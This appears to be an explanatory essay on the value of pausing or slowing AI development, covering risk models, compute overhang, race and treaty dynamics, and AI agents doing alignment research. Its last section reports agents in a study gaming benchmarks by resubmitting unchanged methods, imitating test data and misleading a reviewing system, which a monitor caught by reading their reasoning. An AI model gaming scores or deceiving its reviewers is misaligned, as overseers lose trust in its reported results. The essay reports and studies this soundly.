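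Time may be most valuable at a middle stage, when systems could be very dangerous and AI could have automated much of capabilities research but little of safety research. Before then, the first systems about as capable as people would have few ways to take control, especially if companies were watching for attempts. Much more capable systems might again be fairly easy to make safe, because researchers would have mature methods and AI systems would do most of the safety work.

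Suppose that making AI safe requires 10% of a developer's resources in the first stage, 60% in the second and 20% in the third, and that developers will spend at most 30%. Only the second stage is unsafe, because it requires more than they will spend. An extra month before that stage then helps only if researchers use it to reduce the 60%, or if governments use it to make developers spend more. Nobody has measured how the alignment tax changes as AI advances, so the peak in the second stage is a guess, though a reasonable one.

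### What a year of safety research could achieve

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, built a mathematical model of the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that surpasses top experts at virtually all intellectual work. A company starts out using 50% of its computing power for capabilities research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. Safety research builds up knowledge, *S*, which multiplies the monthly risk of catastrophe by e^−S. It builds up at this speed, relative to normal:

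learning speed = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(safety share ÷ 5%)

Half of the company's normal learning comes from watching the models it has released, which needs no dedicated computing power. The other half grows with the square root of the share of computing power spent on safety. Moving all computing power to safety raises that share from 5% to 100%, a factor of 20. Since √20 is about 4.47, learning speeds up by a factor of only 0.5 + 0.5 × 4.47 ≈ 2.74.

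The table shows the formulas' results for a company that pauses capabilities research for 12 months at the start of the period and then follows its original path. Without a pause, the chance of catastrophe is 75%.

| Share of computing power for safety during the pause | Learning speed | Later risk removed per month | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 4% | 57% |
| 5% | 1.00 | 8% | 40% |
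| 25% | 1.62 | 13% | 24% |
| 55% | 2.16 | 17% | 15% |
| 100% | 2.74 | 21% | 9% |

In this model, the benefit of a pause depends greatly on how the company uses the computing power the pause frees. The chance of catastrophe is 57% if the company uses everything to serve customers, and 15% if it moves the half it had used for capabilities research to safety.

These numbers come from a scenario and are not estimates. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supplied the 75% figure and judged that independent risk assessments and a government limit on risk would reduce it to 40%. Gan modeled that policy as a year's pause and set the productivity of safety research so that the result would be 40%. The model therefore assumes that a year's pause is valuable, so its results can't be evidence for that. The factor of 2.74 depends on two further assumptions, the even split and the square root.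 If all learning depended on computing power, the factor would be 4.47. Many people consider 75% far too high, and Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates were between 5% and 10%.

The formula uses safety research's share of computing power, not the amount it receives. In the model, computing power doubles every six months, which speeds up capabilities research, but safety research with a fixed 5% share gets no faster. This assumes that safety research depends more on time than on computing power. Someone who expects most safety progress to come from large experiments or automated researchers has reason to doubt that assumption.

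Gan uses the model to ask whether a regulator can promise both a limit on monthly risk and a delay of no more than a year. Without any safety knowledge, the final system would exceed the risk limit 57-fold. Reducing the risk 57-fold requires *S* = ln 57, or about 4.05. With all computing power devoted to safety, *S* grows by 0.236 a month, so this takes at least 17.2 months. Development would normally take 18 months, so with the permitted delay it can take up to 30. If safety research is less than 57% (17.2 ÷ 30) as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can meet both limits.

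Gan's proposed policy requires research to be at least 69% as productive. The company spends a year only on safety, then follows its original development schedule a year late and puts all its spare computing power into safety. Customers get no service for 30 months. A company is unlikely to agree to this unless a government forces it to, although less drastic versions are possible if safety research is more productive.

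The model also bears on the argument for delaying a pause until better AI systems are available. If knowledge lasts, the best time for a year's pause is the beginning, whether safety research stays equally productive or becomes three times as productive by the end. If half of early knowledge goes out of date and productivity stays constant, waiting about two months helps by a negligible amount. If productivity also triples, the best time is month 9.2, and the chance of catastrophe is 27% instead of 30%.

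Waiting gains so little because capabilities rise slowly at first. They reach the halfway point only in month 15, so most of the improvement in safety research comes when systems are already very dangerous. By month 16, pausing while devoting the usual 5% to safety would increase total risk, because the company would keep operating a dangerous system when there was little future risk left to prevent. A different path for capabilities could strengthen the case for waiting.

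### Computing power that builds up during a delay

Christiano's concern about unused potential also applies to chips. If developers hold back while data centres keep growing, progress may come in a jump when they resume, leaving safety researchers less time with the most dangerous systems.

Gan's formulas show how large the jump could be. Computing power quadruples in a year, and the speed of capabilities research grows with its square root, so research is twice as fast after a year's pause. If the company goes back to its original 50% share, the number of months it needs, *T*, satisfies:

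2 × (2^(T/12) − 1) = 2^(18/12) − 1

*T* is about 11.2 months instead of 18, so the final system arrives 5.2 months late rather than 12.

The objection is therefore right about the schedule, at least in this model, but the company keeps what it learned about safety during the pause. If that knowledge applies to later systems, a jump does less harm than the schedule suggests, but the lost months at the end matter a great deal if safety researchers have to start again with each new generation.

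A regulator could also prevent the jump. After a year, a company needs only an eighth of its computing power, instead of half, to follow its original development path. Limiting capabilities research to that eighth would preserve the full delay and leave the rest for safety and customers. But the limit would have to continue after the pause ends, and someone would have to check that companies obey it.

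Gan assumes that computing power grows at the same rate regardless of the rules. A long pause might discourage investors and lead companies to order fewer chips, in which case less computing power would build up. A short pause with a known end date probably wouldn't have that effect.

Two related papers from November 2026 use nearly the same model to study competition. In the example in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, three competing companies finish the period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they all followed the rule that was best for them jointly, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 4%. Most of the difference comes from the prize for finishing first. Halving the share of computing power for capabilities research, from 50% to 25%, extends the period only to 22.1 months, because total computing power keeps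 growing.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers two countries that agree to pause AI development. Both keep accumulating chips, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that secretly resumes development can catch up. The country that is behind would need 12 months to reach the frontier if it resumed at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months if it resumed two years later. Because the other country would have less time to respond, both need more monitoring as the pause goes on. In the main example, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth after 18.9 months. Verified safety research by both countries extends this limit to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8.

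Together, the papers suggest that the ideal delay would be hard to sustain. The companies would do best with 51 extra months, but two countries could sustain a complete pause for less than half as long. This comparison is rough because a slowdown and a pause are different policies. The three papers also share an author and most of their inputs, so they don't independently support one another.

Faster safety work doesn't necessarily slow a race either. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* predicts that the White House Accord won't slow development, because it provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed. In the paper's model, requiring every company to spend 25% of its computing power on safety would still reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54% while they race.

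### AI systems that do safety research

If AI systems do much of the research, the number of human researchers is a less reliable guide to how much safety work is lost when AI progress speeds up. Suppose that 10,000 automated safety researchers, each as productive as a person, are working alongside 1,000 people when dangerous systems are close. Losing two weeks would then mean losing 423 researcher-years of work. But a project that speeds up AI may also make those automated researchers available sooner.

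The effect of faster capability progress on safety work depends a good deal on whether automation helps safety research as much as capabilities research. As Chan and colleagues warned, safety is harder to measure than capabilities, and an automated researcher can make good use of hundreds of attempts only if each can be scored reliably.

Suppose automated researchers do any work that has a clear score ten times as fast as people, and don't speed up anything else. If half of safety research and 90% of capabilities research have clear scores, safety research as a whole becomes about 1.8 times as fast and capabilities research about 5.3 times as fast. Safety research would then fall behind capabilities research despite speeding up a lot.

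Chan and colleagues suggest testing for this with randomised trials in which researchers do comparable tasks with and without AI. Companies could run separate trials for safety and capabilities work. Such trials would take more work than surveys, but staff answering a survey can easily misjudge how much faster a tool makes them. People may also use the time they save on safety work to improve capabilities.

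AI systems can already speed up some measurable safety work. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) is about how alignment research could keep up with improving models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether AI agents could reduce ten known faults, including deception, sycophancy and susceptibility to jailbreaks.

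For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried them on a small model and shared their results. Each method could use about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The agents couldn't copy behaviour from a stronger model or train on the test questions, and another AI system checked their code for violations.

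Chen and colleagues tested each method on three to five safety benchmarks and measured how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect score it closed on each. They combined the results with a geometric mean, so a method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scored zero overall. They then tested the best methods on a benchmark the agents hadn't seen, in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

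According to Anthropic's summary, the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the best method also improved the score on the unseen benchmark. In the simulated conversations, the chosen methods reduced almost every fault.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, who had up to eight hours each and covered seven of the faults. The agents overtook the best human idea for each fault after an average of 6.4 hours. The agents cost about $4 an hour in AI model fees, while the people earned $150 an hour. Giving agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

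The setup favored the agents, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which probably benefited from luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat this as a direct comparison. The result shows that agents can search through many methods cheaply, but not that they have better ideas than experienced researchers.

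In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to make an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8 safer. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The early version had already had some safety training, and Sonnet 5's score is probably inflated because it was optimising for the same kind of test that produced the score. The result is still encouraging because developers may eventually need weaker systems to help make stronger ones safe.

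The study provides less evidence about the balance between safety and capabilities. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly lowered scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. They describe the accepted methods as "largely preserving" general capability, and small losses could have passed the check. The check also didn't reject methods that made a model more capable, so passing it doesn't show that the strict rule was met. The study also didn't test whether the safety gains would persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

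A monitor found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. Others imitated the benchmark in their training data or misled the system that reviewed their proposals, and a few cheated in more than one way. None of the cheating attempts became a reported method. The monitor could read the agents' reasoning, where they often stated their intentions openly, but future agents may be harder to catch.

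These results are compatible with the warning from Chan and colleagues, because the study covered only faults that researchers already knew how to measure. Chen and colleagues share the concern. They say alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities because they expect some serious failures to appear only after an AI agent has worked for days, which would make each test slow and expensive. Rare or new failures may have no benchmark at all, so agents would have nothing to optimise.

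Anthropic has released the software so that other researchers can use it to align their own models. Most of the process, from reading the literature to training a model and comparing scores, isn't specific to safety. Someone who replaced the safety benchmarks with coding or mathematics tests could probably use much of it for capabilities research, where good benchmarks are easier to find.
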